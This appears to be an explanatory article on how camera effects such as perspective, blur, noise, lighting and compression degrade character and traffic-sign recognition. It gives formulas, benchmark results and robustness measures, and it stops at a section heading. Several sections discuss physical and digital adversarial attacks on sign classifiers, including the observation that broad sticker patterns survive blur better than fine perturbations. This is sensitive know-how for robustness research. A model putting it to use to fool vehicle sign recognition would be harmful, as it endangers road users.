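# How perspective, blur, noise and lighting affect machine reading of characters and road signs

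## How a camera changes a printed character or sign

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into characters that a computer can store, search and edit. Traffic sign recognition (TSR) finds and identifies road signs in a camera image. Both deal with flat objects of standard design, either letters of a known alphabet or symbols from a national catalogue of signs. But the software works from a photograph or scan, which depends on the viewing angle, light, lens, sensor and image processing as well as on the design. The changes these factors cause, called acquisition effects, can be large. Pixel by pixel, a clear photo of a "30" sign may differ less from a clear photo of an "80" sign than from a photo of the same "30" sign taken at dusk from a moving car.

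### What the two kinds of system take in and put out

An OCR system converts a picture of a page, a receipt or a street scene into text, often with the position of each line. The usual industrial design has two stages, which Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PP-OCRv5*, describe for a small system from the Chinese company Baidu. One network finds the lines of text, the software cuts each line out, and a second network reads its characters. *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026), a paper on document reading, describes this design as still widely adopted. Newer systems skip the cutting. Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026), in *LightOnOCR*, present a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and writes text) that converts a page image directly into text in reading order. Cui and colleagues object that such models locate text only roughly on the page and, when the image is poor, may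 write plausible words that are not there. On a blurred page, these errors are harder to notice than a string of garbage.

A traffic sign recognition (TSR) system takes frames from a camera behind the windscreen and outputs each sign's type and position in the frame. The car can then show the sign on the dashboard or act on it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) searched manufacturers' websites and manuals and found TSR in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

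Finding a sign and classifying it are different tasks. A detector searches a whole street scene and draws a box around each sign it finds. It can miss a sign or report one that does not exist. A classifier assigns the contents of one box a label from a fixed list, so its typical error is the wrong label. Some networks do both jobs in a single pass, which is fast but tends to mislabel small or distant signs. *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) therefore uses a fast detector to locate the sign and passes a higher-resolution cut-out to a separate classifier with 35 labels. Other label lists are longer. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), the field's best-known test set, has 43 classes, and the collection that Zhao, Qi and colleagues assembled from many countries in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) has 454.

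Much of the published evidence covers only classifiers. The images in GTSRB are already cropped to roughly the size of the sign, so a high score on it does not show whether a car would have found the sign.

### From the object to the image file

Let *w* describe how light or dark the flat object is at each point (*u*, *v*) of its surface. Light from that surface goes through the following steps on its way to the classifier.

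Viewpoint comes first. For a flat surface, a 3×3 matrix called a homography captures the whole effect of perspective. With entries h₁₁ to h₃₃, it sends the point (*u*, *v*) to

u′ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)
v′ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + h₃₃)

The shared division makes far parts of the surface shrink more than near ones. The matrix has nine entries, but only eight are independent because multiplying them all by the same nonzero number changes nothing. Real photographs show only a small part of the possible range of distortions. People who photograph a receipt on a table tend to tilt the phone to keep its shadow off the paper, which makes the rectangle appear as a trapezoid. Nakada and Tanaka (2025), in *Robustness of Structured Data Extraction from Perspectively Distorted Documents*, checked 200 receipt photographs by eye and classed 60.5% as symmetrical trapezoids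 and 35.5% as rectangles.

Lighting and exposure change the brightness of the image *I*:

I′ = g·I + b

The gain *g* increases or reduces the difference between dark and light, and the offset *b* adds the same amount everywhere, as haze or glare does. A shadow that falls across half a sign gives the two halves different gains. A sensor also has a maximum value, and once the white background and a pale symbol have both reached it, no later correction can separate them.

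The lens and any movement then blur the image. The operation is a convolution with a kernel *k*, a small table of weights that add up to one:

I′(u, v) = Σ k(i, j) · I(u − i, v − j), summed over all i and j

Blur replaces each point in the image with a weighted average of the points around it. The pattern of weights, called the kernel, is roughly a disc when the lens is out of focus. When the camera or car moves during the exposure, the kernel is a line that gets longer with speed and exposure time. Blur fills small gaps first, such as the openings that distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a "c" from an "o".

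The sensor divides this smooth image into pixels:

I[m, n] = average of I(u, v) over the area of pixel (m, n)

A distant road sign may be only a few dozen pixels wide in the image, and any detail smaller than a pixel merges with its surroundings. Worse, detail slightly too fine for the pixel grid can turn into broad false stripes, an effect called moiré. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) lists moiré among the camera faults that a recogniser has to handle.

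Noise enters as each pixel measures its share of light. A standard description, which *FBI-Denoiser* (2021) uses, has two parts:

Y = α·P + N, with variance α²λ + σ²

Here λ is the amount of light the pixel should receive, P is a random count with mean λ, α is the sensor's scaling factor, and N is random error with standard deviation σ. Light arrives in separate photons, so the count fluctuates even when the scene is steady, and it fluctuates more in brighter light. The electronics add a second fluctuation that stays the same in bright and dark areas. In the dark, a camera can keep the shutter open longer, which collects more light but also causes more motion blur. It can also raise its electronic gain to brighten the picture, but *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) explains that this multiplies the noise along with the signal.

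What follows is computation inside the camera. Most colour sensors have a red, green or blue filter over each pixel, so two of the three colour values are missing everywhere. Demosaicing fills them in from the neighbours. For a missing green value the simplest rule is

G = (G_up + G_down + G_left + G_right) / 4

which is an average of the four nearest green pixels, and it can leave coloured fringes along the edge of a letter. After steps that reduce noise, correct colour and compress the range of brightness, the camera usually sharpens:

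I′ = I + a·(I − blurred copy of I)

The difference between an image and its own blurred copy is mostly edges, so adding it back with strength *a* makes edges crisper. Too much sharpening draws pale and dark halos around strokes. JPEG compression comes last. It splits the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength *c* of each pattern to a multiple of a step size *q*:

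c′ = q · round(c / q)

Fine patterns usually get the coarsest rounding, and that is why heavily compressed text has a dirty shimmer around the letters.

Compression and sharpening can also affect recognition. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 networks that turn images into lists of numbers for other software to use. From those numbers alone, a simple classifier could tell how much an image had been compressed or sharpened, with over 80% accuracy for some of the networks trained on images paired with text. When images of the wrong category shared the test image's processing and images of the right category did not, the processing could shift the prediction towards the wrong category. The experiment deliberately created this situation, so it shows that such errors are possible but not how often they occur in use.

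### Printers and scanners

For printed text the chain starts earlier, with the printer. A basic black printer can put ink on a spot or leave it bare, and nothing in between. It renders grey by dithering, that is, by printing a pattern of dots whose density imitates the shade:

d(u, v) = 1 if w(u, v) > t(u, v), otherwise 0

A printer that uses dithering lays down ink only where the design is darker than a threshold *t*, which varies from dot to dot so that a mid-grey area comes out about half covered. At reading distance the eye blends the dots, but a scanner or a close-up camera may record them individually, or produce moiré when the dot pattern and the pixel grid nearly match. Ink also spreads into paper and thickens strokes, while a worn cartridge thins them. Plain black letters on white paper contain almost no grey, so dithering hardly affects them. It matters far more for patterns that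 depend on faint differences in shade, as many images designed to fool classifiers do.

A scanner avoids some of a camera's problems by holding the page flat against glass and lighting it evenly. This leaves a little rotation and almost no perspective distortion, but the scanner still blurs, samples and compresses the image and adds noise. Developers of OCR systems imitate several of these effects in training. Taghadouini and colleagues thin and thicken the strokes on their training pages, tilt and shear the pages slightly, and bend them with mild warps. Each page has a 22% chance of at least one of these changes.

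### The acquisition model

Frosio and Kautz (2023), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, write the whole chain as a single function:

x = A(w)

An acquisition model *A* turns an object's appearance *w* into a captured image *x*. Each use draws a new angle, amount of blur and noise at random, so one letter can yield any number of different images. Frosio and Kautz wrote their model for printed characters, partly to redesign the characters. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed one to generate 105,500 artificial images of German road signs.

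| Effect | Printed characters (Frosio and Kautz) | Road signs (Sielemann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Rotation up to 5°, shift up to 5 pixels, random perspective distortion | Random camera direction; sideways angle with a typical spread of 21° for signs on vertical poles |
| Light | Small random changes in brightness, contrast and colour | 327 photographed surroundings as light sources, tree shadows, errors in exposure and white balance |
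| Blur | Gaussian blur with a width of 0.01 to 1 pixel | Blur of a specific 35 mm lens, plus motion blur 0 to 10 pixels long |
| Noise | Same strength in light and dark areas, from 0.2 to 25 steps on the 0–255 scale | Strength depends on the lighting |
| Processing | None | Sharpening and demosaicing errors |

Sielemann and colleagues trained one classifier only on their artificial signs and another on real GTSRB photographs, then tested both on real photographs. The first got 98.3% right and the second 99.9%, so the simulation is a close substitute for a camera in training. The researchers are more cautious about using artificial images to test a system, because a test has to predict how much accuracy will drop on real roads, and a simulation can be good enough for training without being accurate enough for that.

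The order of the steps inside *A* also matters. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) gives the example of blurring an image and shrinking it. If the image is blurred first, shrinking it also narrows the blur, as if a sign with faded edges had moved away. If it is shrunk first, the blur keeps its full width in pixels however small the sign has become, as with an unfocused lens, and the result is much harder to read.

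The order of blur and noise matters just as much. In a camera the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so the grain in a real photograph is sharp even where the picture is soft. If the noise is added first, the blur averages much of the grain away. *CURE* (2026), a paper on repairing damaged images, therefore applies blur, then noise, then JPEG compression. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) also converts the camera's data to values proportional to light before adding blur, then back to raw sensor values before adding noise, and only then produces a viewable picture. Adding noise to raw values matters because in-camera processing changes noise so much that settings measured on raw data no longer hold for the finished picture, according to *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images* (2022). Many tests of recognisers instead add plain random noise to finished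 image files. Frosio and Kautz list noise before blur in their description of *A*. If the program runs the steps in that order, its characters have smoother grain than a camera would produce.

### Three kinds of robustness

Robustness means continued accuracy when the input changes, and the word covers three different situations. Consider a round speed-limit sign with the number 30.

When a moving car photographs a road sign on a wet evening, the image can be so dark, grainy and smeared that a 3 looks like an 8, though nobody intended it to. Corruption robustness is a classifier's accuracy under conditions like these. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines it as the probability that the classifier *f* still gives the right label *y* after a corruption *c* is applied to the image, averaged over corruptions according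 to how often they occur in the world.

average over c of P[ f(c(x)) = y ]

Now leave the sign and the weather alone and suppose that somebody intercepts the image file between the camera and the classifier. This person raises or lowers each pixel by a tiny amount, chosen by calculation so that the classifier answers "80". That is a digital attack. A perturbation bound ε limits the change to any pixel; with ε = 8/255, no pixel may move by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to notice. What counts here is the worst case within the bound:

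minimum over all δ with |δ| ≤ ε of P[ f(x + δ) = y ]

A physical attack changes the object. Somebody puts stickers on the plate or hangs a printed poster over it. The attacker has no control over the pixels, because the altered sign still has to pass through the printer and then through *A*, at every distance and angle from which the car might photograph it. In the same notation the attacker wants a change δ to the sign that makes

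average over A of P[ f(A(w + δ)) = y ]

as small as possible. The stickers may be plainly visible, so the limit is usually the area they cover and not ε. Wang and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which stop the system from detecting a real sign, from appearing attacks, which make it report a sign that is not there.

A good result in one of these situations is weak evidence about the others. The intercepted file never goes through a lens after the attack, so a pattern of one-step pixel changes can work perfectly there but be lost when the image is printed. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) points out that images optimised to deceive a classifier may not resemble anything that weather or a dirty lens would produce, and tests sign detectors on simulated rain, haze and blur instead.

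### Measures of performance

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs a system gets right with no attack. Clean inputs can include degraded images, as in Frosio and Kautz's character tests, where the clean images had already been rotated, blurred and had noise added. Robust accuracy is the share the system still gets right under a stated attack, and it is less informative when the attack is weak.

Certified error does not depend on the choice of attack. A program considers all images within ε of the original together and calculates limits on the classifier's scores. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within ε can succeed. Certified error is the share of inputs for which this proof fails. It somewhat overstates the danger because the calculated limits are loose. Frosio and Kautz report results for classifiers of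 handwritten digits, with ε equal to a tenth of the brightness range. An ordinary classifier had 0.81% error on clean images, 89.02% under attack and 100% certified error. One trained for provable robustness had 0.92%, 2.00% and 5.41%, so its true worst-case error lies between 2.00% and 5.41%.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. For an attack on a car's sign recognition, an attempt could be one video frame or one complete drive past the sign. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A sticker that hides the sign in nine frames out of ten would therefore have a 90% success rate per frame, but could fail on every drive because the system needs to detect the sign only briefly.

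Evaluating a detection system also requires precision, the share of the signs it reports that are really there, and recall, the share of real signs it reports. The common measure for text is the character error rate, which is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the true text. It treats all characters alike, although a wrong digit in a total does more harm than a wrong letter in a greeting. *Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026) compared systems that answer questions about text in degraded images and found that lower character and word error rates did not consistently go with better answers, because a model can often guess a misread word from its context.

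Simulated degradations come in severity levels, usually 1 to 5, that have no common unit. Temel and colleagues set theirs by eye, so that level 1 leaves signs as visible as before and level 5 makes small, distant signs nearly impossible to see. The underlying settings rise unevenly; for noise they are 20, 40, 60, 70 and 71. *SwordBench* (2026) excludes level 5 from its tests on a widely used set of degraded photographs because the degradation often hides the object.

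That set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 corruptions at five levels to photographs of everyday things. Its summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption *c*, one adds up the classifier's error rates E over the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE(c) = [E₁(c) + … + E₅(c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

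The mCE is the average of the 15 results, written as a percentage. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, meaning it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on degraded images. Part of the improvement came from better performance on clear photographs, where its error was 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. The relative mCE subtracts the error on clear photographs first, so it measures only the additional error from corruption. By that measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress between the two networks.

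## What can be calculated before any test

Geometry and optics limit what a camera can record, regardless of the classifier. Short formulas give the number of pixels on a sign, how far it smears during the exposure and how much of each detail remains after blur. In this example, a sign 0.6 m wide stands 4 m to the side of the camera's path, and a car approaches it at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s).

### Pixels on the sign

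The simplest model of a lens is a pinhole, a single point through which every ray of light passes in a straight line. If the image is *N* pixels wide and the camera's horizontal field of view is α, the focal length in pixels is

F = N / (2 · tan(α/2))

A flat object of width *W* that faces the camera at distance *Z* then has an image width of

p = F · W / Z

*Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover* (Sultan, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas to plan the camera of a student-built vehicle. It treats the result as an estimate of sampling, not a guarantee of recognition.

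For an image 1,920 pixels wide and a field of view of 60°, the focal length F is 1,920 / (2 × 0.577) = 1,663 pixels. At 50 m, a sign 0.6 m wide is 1,663 × 0.6 / 50 = 20 pixels wide in the image. It reaches 30 pixels at 33 m, and the car covers that distance in 0.9 seconds. Zhao and colleagues classify sign images smaller than 30×30 pixels as low-clarity, and every network they tested was less accurate on these images than on the full test set.

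Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026) recorded the driving data for *DrivIng* with an Audi that had four such cameras. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, whose front camera has a slightly narrower view. Two research cameras have much narrower views. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) uses a 38° lens, and Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025), in *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, model a 24.9° lens for General Motors.

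| Camera | Image width (pixels) | Field of view | Focal length (pixels) | Sign width at 50 m (pixels) | Sign reaches 30 pixels at | Time left at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rößle and colleagues | 1,920 | 60° | 1,663 | 20 | 33 m | 0.9 s |
| *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* | 1,920 | 50.4° | 2,040 | 24 | 41 m | 1.1 s |
| *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation* | 2,880 | 38° | 3,967 | 48 | 79 m | 2.2 s |
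| Bar-Shalom and colleagues | 2,048 | 24.9° | 4,638 | 56 | 93 m | 2.6 s |

With a narrower lens, a sign becomes readable from farther away but also leaves the picture sooner. A sign 4 m to the side leaves a 60° view when the car is 7 m away, and a 24.9° view when the car is 18 m away. The pinhole model only approximates real lenses. For the 38° lens, the formula gives a focal length of 4,182 pixels, about 5% more than the stated 3,967.

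A sign's width matters less than the width of its details. If the digits have strokes 4 cm wide, separated by 4 cm gaps, each stroke covers 1.3 pixels at 50 m. Telling strokes from gaps requires at least two pixels for each pair of stroke and gap, and the 60° camera provides fewer than that beyond 67 m. Print at close range gets far more pixels. If a page 210 mm wide fills an image 3,000 pixels wide, a lower-case letter 2 mm high gets 29 pixels, about as many as the whole road sign at 35 m.

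Extra pixels help only while the lens can resolve finer detail. Light spreads as it passes through any opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small disc. The disc's diameter is 2.44 times the wavelength times the f-number, which is the focal length divided by the width of the opening. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared apertures from f/1.8 to f/3.4 on a sensor with pixels 3.45 thousandths of a millimetre across. For green light, the disc is 0.7 pixels wide at f/1.8 and 1.3 pixels wide at f/3.4. Halving the pixel size at f/3.4 would mostly spread the same disc over more pixels.

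All this assumes a sign that squarely faces the camera. If the sign is turned by an angle θ, its width shrinks and its height does not:

p = F · W · cos θ / Z

At 21°, the typical spread of sideways angles in the artificial signs of Sielemann and colleagues, a width of 20 pixels shrinks to about 19. At 60° it shrinks to 10. The cosine approximates the full homography well when the sign is far away. Even at 60°, one edge of the sign is just 0.52 m farther from the camera than the other, about 1% of a 50 m viewing distance. The cosine works less well for a page close to a phone. If the phone is 30 cm from the middle of an A4 page that tilts lengthwise by 30°, the far end looks 60% as wide as the near end.

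### Motion blur

Driving towards a sign moves its image outwards from the centre of the picture. A sign at sideways distance *X* appears F · X / Z pixels from the centre. During an exposure of length *t* the car travels v · t, and the image of the sign moves by about

b = F · X · v · t / Z²

The car travels 0.361 m during a 10 ms exposure. At 50 m the blur is 1,663 × 4 × 0.361 / 2,500 = 0.96 pixels, and at 20 m it is 6.0 pixels. The sign's width in pixels is proportional to 1/Z, where Z is the distance to the sign, but the blur is proportional to 1/Z², so the blur covers a larger fraction of the sign as the car gets closer.

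| Distance | Sign width (pixels) | Blur at 10 ms (pixels) | The same blur, measured on the sign | Blur at 1 ms (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 10 | 0.2 | 1.4 cm | 0.02 |
| 50 m | 20 | 1.0 | 2.9 cm | 0.1 |
| 33 m | 30 | 2.2 | 4.4 cm | 0.2 |
| 20 m | 50 | 6.0 | 7.2 cm | 0.6 |
| 10 m | 100 | 24 | 14.4 cm | 2.4 |

At 20 m, then, the smear is wider than a 4 cm stroke, even though the stroke itself now covers more than three pixels. The camera resolves side-to-side detail best roughly where one pixel and the blur cover the same width on the sign, which happens at

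Z = √(F · X · v · t) = 49 m

for a 10 ms exposure and at about 15 m for 1 ms. Vertical detail suffers less. If the sign is 1 m higher than the camera, it smears upwards only a quarter as far as it smears sideways.

Blur depends heavily on the camera's direction. *Enhanced Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Vehicles Using Imperfect Communication* (2024) gives a general formula that includes the angle between the motion and the image plane. Blur is greatest, at F · v · t / Z, when the two are parallel, as with a camera that looks out of a side window. At 50 m that is 12 pixels, compared with one for the forward camera. Blur also depends on position in the scene, and a sign straight ahead hardly smears. *Vehicle Kinematics-Based Image Augmentation against Motion Blur for Object Detectors* (2023) notes that developers who blur training images have paid little attention to where objects are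 and how the car moves, and proposes a method that models both.

Many electronic signs use light-emitting diodes (LEDs) that flash too fast for the eye to notice. *Super-Exposure Pixels Mitigate LED Flicker in the Most Demanding Automotive Environments* (Velichko, 2024) explains that a short exposure can fall between two flashes, so that lit parts of the sign look dark. At 100 flashes per second, an exposure has to last 10 ms to be sure of covering a full cycle, which is far longer than a printed sign needs in sunlight. According to EEJournal, one automotive sensor extends its exposure to 11 ms for this reason. A longer exposure reduces flicker but increases motion blur, which *ISET-LFM* (Jamdar, 2026) describes as a basic trade-off.

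Collecting less light over the same period does not shorten the smear. Silsby, Velichko and colleagues built a sensor that gathers light in short slices spread over 10 ms (*A 1.2MP 1/3” CMOS Image Sensor with Light Flicker Mitigation*). The slices add up to only 0.2 ms, which prevents a bright scene from saturating the pixels. The sign still moves between the first slice and the last, so the smear is as long as in a continuous 10 ms exposure.

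Without flashing lights, a shorter exposure reduces blur but makes the image noisier. Suppose a pixel collects 1,000 photons in 10 ms. The noise, or random variation in that count, is about √1,000, or 32, so the signal is about 32 times the noise. In 1 ms the pixel collects 100 photons and the ratio falls to 10. Blur drops to a tenth of its previous value, while the signal-to-noise ratio drops to about a third, or lower once noise from the electronics is included. *A Dataset and Model for Realistic License Plate Deblurring* (2024) describes how to record the effect of exposure on real vehicles. Two identical cameras film the same number plates on a road with a 70 km/h limit, one with an extremely short exposure and the other with a longer one.

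### What blur removes and what it keeps

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad to fine. Gaussian blur, whose weights follow a bell curve of width σ, keeps each pattern in place and reduces its contrast. A pattern with ν cycles per pixel keeps this share of its strength:

exp(−2π² · σ² · ν²)

The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, so its frequency is ν = 0.5 cycles per pixel. Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel leaves e^−4.93, or 0.7%, of its contrast. A pattern that repeats every 20 pixels has ν = 0.05, and the same blur leaves e^−0.049, or 95%, of its contrast.

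| Pattern repeats every | σ = 0.5 pixels | σ = 1 pixel | σ = 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 29% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 4 pixels | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 8 pixels | 93% | 73% | 29% |
| 20 pixels | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A digital attack might raise and lower alternate columns of pixels by 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. A blur of one pixel reduces this pattern to 0.06 of a step, which the camera loses when it rounds brightness to whole steps. Sharpening cannot bring it back; at strength *a* = 1, sharpening at most doubles a pattern.

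Letter strokes start with much more contrast. Black strokes 2 pixels wide, separated by white gaps of the same width, form a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels. The same blur reduces the difference between stroke and gap from 255 grey levels to 74, which is still easy to measure. Strokes 10 pixels wide lose almost no contrast, though their edges soften.

By this formula, blur does little to weaken broad changes. An 8-step perturbation that repeats every 20 pixels still has a strength of 7.6 steps after blurring. A sticker 20 cm wide covers 17 pixels at 20 m and may differ from the sign by 200 steps, so blur softens its outline but leaves its middle almost unchanged. An attacker who expects a camera can therefore use broad patterns instead of fine ones, though a faint broad pattern may be less effective at changing the classifier's answer.

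Distance removes detail in the same way. If an image 224 pixels wide is printed at the size of the sign, each camera pixel at 50 m averages 11 image columns. This averaging removes any pattern that alternates from column to column, even without lens blur.

Real blur is less regular than a Gaussian. Bar-Shalom and colleagues traced rays of light through a lens and windscreen for 19 distances between 10 and 100 m, and found that the blur varied with distance and colour. Motion blur differs even more, because it acts in only one direction. A smear of length *L* multiplies patterns along that direction by

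sin(π · L · ν) / (π · L · ν)

The 6-pixel smear at 20 m completely erases a pattern that repeats every 6 pixels. A pattern that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 21% of its contrast, but with light and dark swapped (a value of −21%). A sideways smear does not affect horizontal stripes, however fine they are.

JPEG compression removes weak patterns by rounding them. If the step size for a fine pattern is 50, any strength below 25 becomes zero. A perturbation that randomly raises or lowers every pixel by 8 spreads over all 64 patterns of a JPEG block, with a typical strength of 8 in each. Rounding therefore removes most of its fine part, except where the image's own value is already close to a rounding boundary. A change in overall brightness adds the same amount to every pixel and leaves the perturbation intact. In practice, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Examples in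 the Physical World* that blur, noise and JPEG undid many more digital attacks than brightness or contrast changes did, but never all of them.

### Natural changes and small perturbation bounds

Many defences come with a result for one perturbation bound, often ε = 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Everyday acquisition effects easily exceed that bound. Shifting a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes the pixels along it by the full 255 steps. A pixel that the edge crosses records the average of its black and white parts, so a shift of 8/255 of a pixel, or about 0.03, is enough to reach the bound. At 50 m, where one pixel covers 3 cm of the sign, that shift is less than a millimetre. If blur with σ = 1 pixel has softened the edge, the limit rises to about 2.4 mm, still far less than a car moves between two frames.

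A brightness shift of 10% of the scale moves every pixel by about 25 steps, three times the bound of 8. A 10% increase in gain raises a black area only from 10 to 11, but it raises a white area from 200 to 220, well outside the bound. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 steps moves about 11% of pixels by more than 8 steps, or about 44 of the 400 pixels in a 20×20 image of a sign.

A proof that no perturbation within 8/255 can change the classifier's answer therefore does not cover any of these images, though the classifier may still read them correctly.

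Widening the bound does not solve the problem. Frosio and Kautz used a bound of a tenth of the brightness range for handwritten digits, which would just include a 10% brightness shift but not the shifted edge. When ε reaches half the range, an attacker can turn every black and every white pixel the same mid-grey. A "30" and an "80" then become the same blank square, so no classifier could meet the requirement. A useful guarantee for cameras needs to limit the settings of the acquisition model instead, for example to shifts of up to one pixel combined with gains from 0.9 to 1.1. These limits allow large changes to individual pixels, but only in combinations that a camera would produce.

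### When two characters give the same image

If blur makes two characters identical in every pixel, a classifier must give the same answer for both. When both characters are equally common, that answer is wrong half the time. More training, a larger network or an enlarged image cannot change that. Zhao and colleagues resize every sign to 224×224 pixels, which gives a 30×30-pixel sign 56 times as many pixels but adds no detail.

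*Detection of the Group of Traffic Signs with Central Slice Theorem* (2019) tested a recogniser on real street images where signs about 25 m away measured 20×20 pixels. On some signs, five separate lines had merged into one, and some images were hard to identify even by eye.

Noise makes the limit gradual. Suppose two candidate images differ by *c* steps in *n* pixels and agree everywhere else, and each pixel has independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation *s*. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is

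Q( c · √n / (2s) )

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. Let the openings that distinguish a 3 from an 8 cover 8 pixels, with 10 steps of contrast left after blur, and let the noise also be 10 steps. The argument of Q is then 1.41 and the lowest possible error is 8%. At twice the distance the openings cover 2 pixels, and the error rises to 24% even if their contrast stays the same.

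These limits apply to a single image. Four frames with independent noise would reduce the 8% to 0.2%, as long as some contrast remains in each. If blur has removed the difference completely, more frames with the same blur add no information, and the system needs a sharper view or other evidence. For example, a map might show that the road has no 80 km/h stretch, and the rest of a word can identify an unreadable letter.

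A trained network can do much worse than the limit. The formula for the lowest error assumes a classifier that knows both candidate images exactly, including their position and brightness, and makes the best use of every pixel. A network has to learn this from examples, and if those were sharp, it may misread a blurred sign whose digits are still distinguishable. Whether the 7.6 surviving steps of a broad perturbation fool the network also depends on which patterns it has learned to use. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* therefore goes beyond formulas for blur and noise. It simulates images with both, then runs text recognition and stop-sign detection on them to see which measures of image quality predict the errors.

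## Tests of sign classifiers on degraded images

Researchers can calculate how much of a sign's detail reaches the classifier, but they have to test a trained network to measure how well it uses that detail. They test it either on good photographs degraded with software or on photographs that were already poor.

### Twelve conditions, one at a time

*CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) is a standard collection of road-sign images degraded by software. It contains more than two million images cut from street video, some filmed by cameras on a van in Belgium and the rest rendered by a game engine. The signs belong to 14 types that occur in both sources, such as stop, no entry and speed limit. Before cutting out the signs, the researchers used a visual-effects program to add one of twelve conditions to the video at one of five levels.

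They then trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clean real images and tested them on 3,334 real images for each condition and level. One was a small neural network. The other six applied two older statistical methods to pixel brightness, pixel colour or edge directions.

A companion dataset, CURE-TSD, keeps the full video frames, so it can also be used to test detectors. In 2019, Temel and colleagues used its Belgian videos to compare the two best entries from a competition. The table lists these as detectors A and B and shows the change in recall, the share of signs found, relative to clean video.

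| Condition | Accuracy of the seven classifiers | Recall, detector A | Recall, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codec error (parts of the picture shift) | Down at least 30 points at level 1, 46 at level 5 | −95% | −89% |
| Overexposure | Down at least 27 points at severe levels | −98% | −66% |
| Gaussian blur | Down at least 27 points at severe levels | −89% | +6% |
| Lens blur | Down at least 27 points at severe levels | −59% | +11% |
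| Loss of colour | Down at least 10 points for colour and edge methods, steady for brightness methods | −100% | −10% |
| Rain | Steepest fall at level 1 for most methods | −100% | −35% |
| Noise | Steady fall for the neural network and edge methods | −68% | −39% |
| Snow | All methods end at a similar accuracy | −87% | −14% |
| Haze | Fairly steady, except for edge methods | −100% | −2% |
| Dirty lens | Does not always fall as the level rises | −87% | −8% |
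| Shadow | Slight fall | −21% | −17% |
| Darkening | Down a few points at most | −52% | 0% |

Darkening did so little harm to the classifiers because of their preprocessing. All seven divided each image by its overall strength, and a gain *g* that multiplies every pixel then cancels out:

g·I / √Σ(g·I)² = I / √ΣI²

Suppose a sign has a white background at 208 on the 0–255 scale and black digits at 16. If a filter makes the image 16 times darker, the values become 13 and 1. Their ratio is unchanged, so the division restores the original picture. If a filter makes the image 16 times brighter, both values reach the maximum of 255 and the digits can't be recovered. This is why every classifier lost at least 27 points on overexposed images.

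Blur is also hard to correct this way because it weakens fine patterns far more than broad ones. The strongest lens blur had a radius of 10 pixels, so each point spread into a disc about 20 pixels wide. With the 60° camera from the earlier example, a sign 0.6 m wide appears only 20 pixels wide at 50 m, and the smallest signs in the Belgian video were about 10 pixels wide. At these sizes, the blur mixes the whole sign with its surroundings.

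The researchers cropped each sign at its original position, but codec errors may have moved part or all of it elsewhere. Some of the loss in performance therefore comes from images that no longer contain the sign. Performance falls early with rain because raindrops cover the whole scene even at level 1, whereas new dirt on a lens may miss the sign entirely.

Detector A lost half its recall in darkened video, so much of the classifiers' resistance to darkness came from their preprocessing. Removing colour left detector A finding almost nothing but hardly affected detector B.

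Detector B looks robust mainly because it found only 7% of the signs even on clean video, compared with 29% for detector A. Its 11% gain in recall under lens blur means it found about one more sign in every hundred. Temel and colleagues suggest that blur may have removed some of the fine detail that causes false detections, but such a small change from such a low base is weak evidence for any explanation.

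These systems are primitive by today's standards, but researchers still use the CURE-TSR dataset. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 19,610 of its clean images. The network classified 57.9% of signs correctly in the heaviest rain and fewer than 70% in the heaviest snow. Training on generated rain raised accuracy in the heaviest rain to 70.2% at best. In the heaviest rain and snow, the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy was more than 30 percentage points, so a car that ignored only low-confidence answers would still accept many wrong ones.

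### Small signs in a current benchmark

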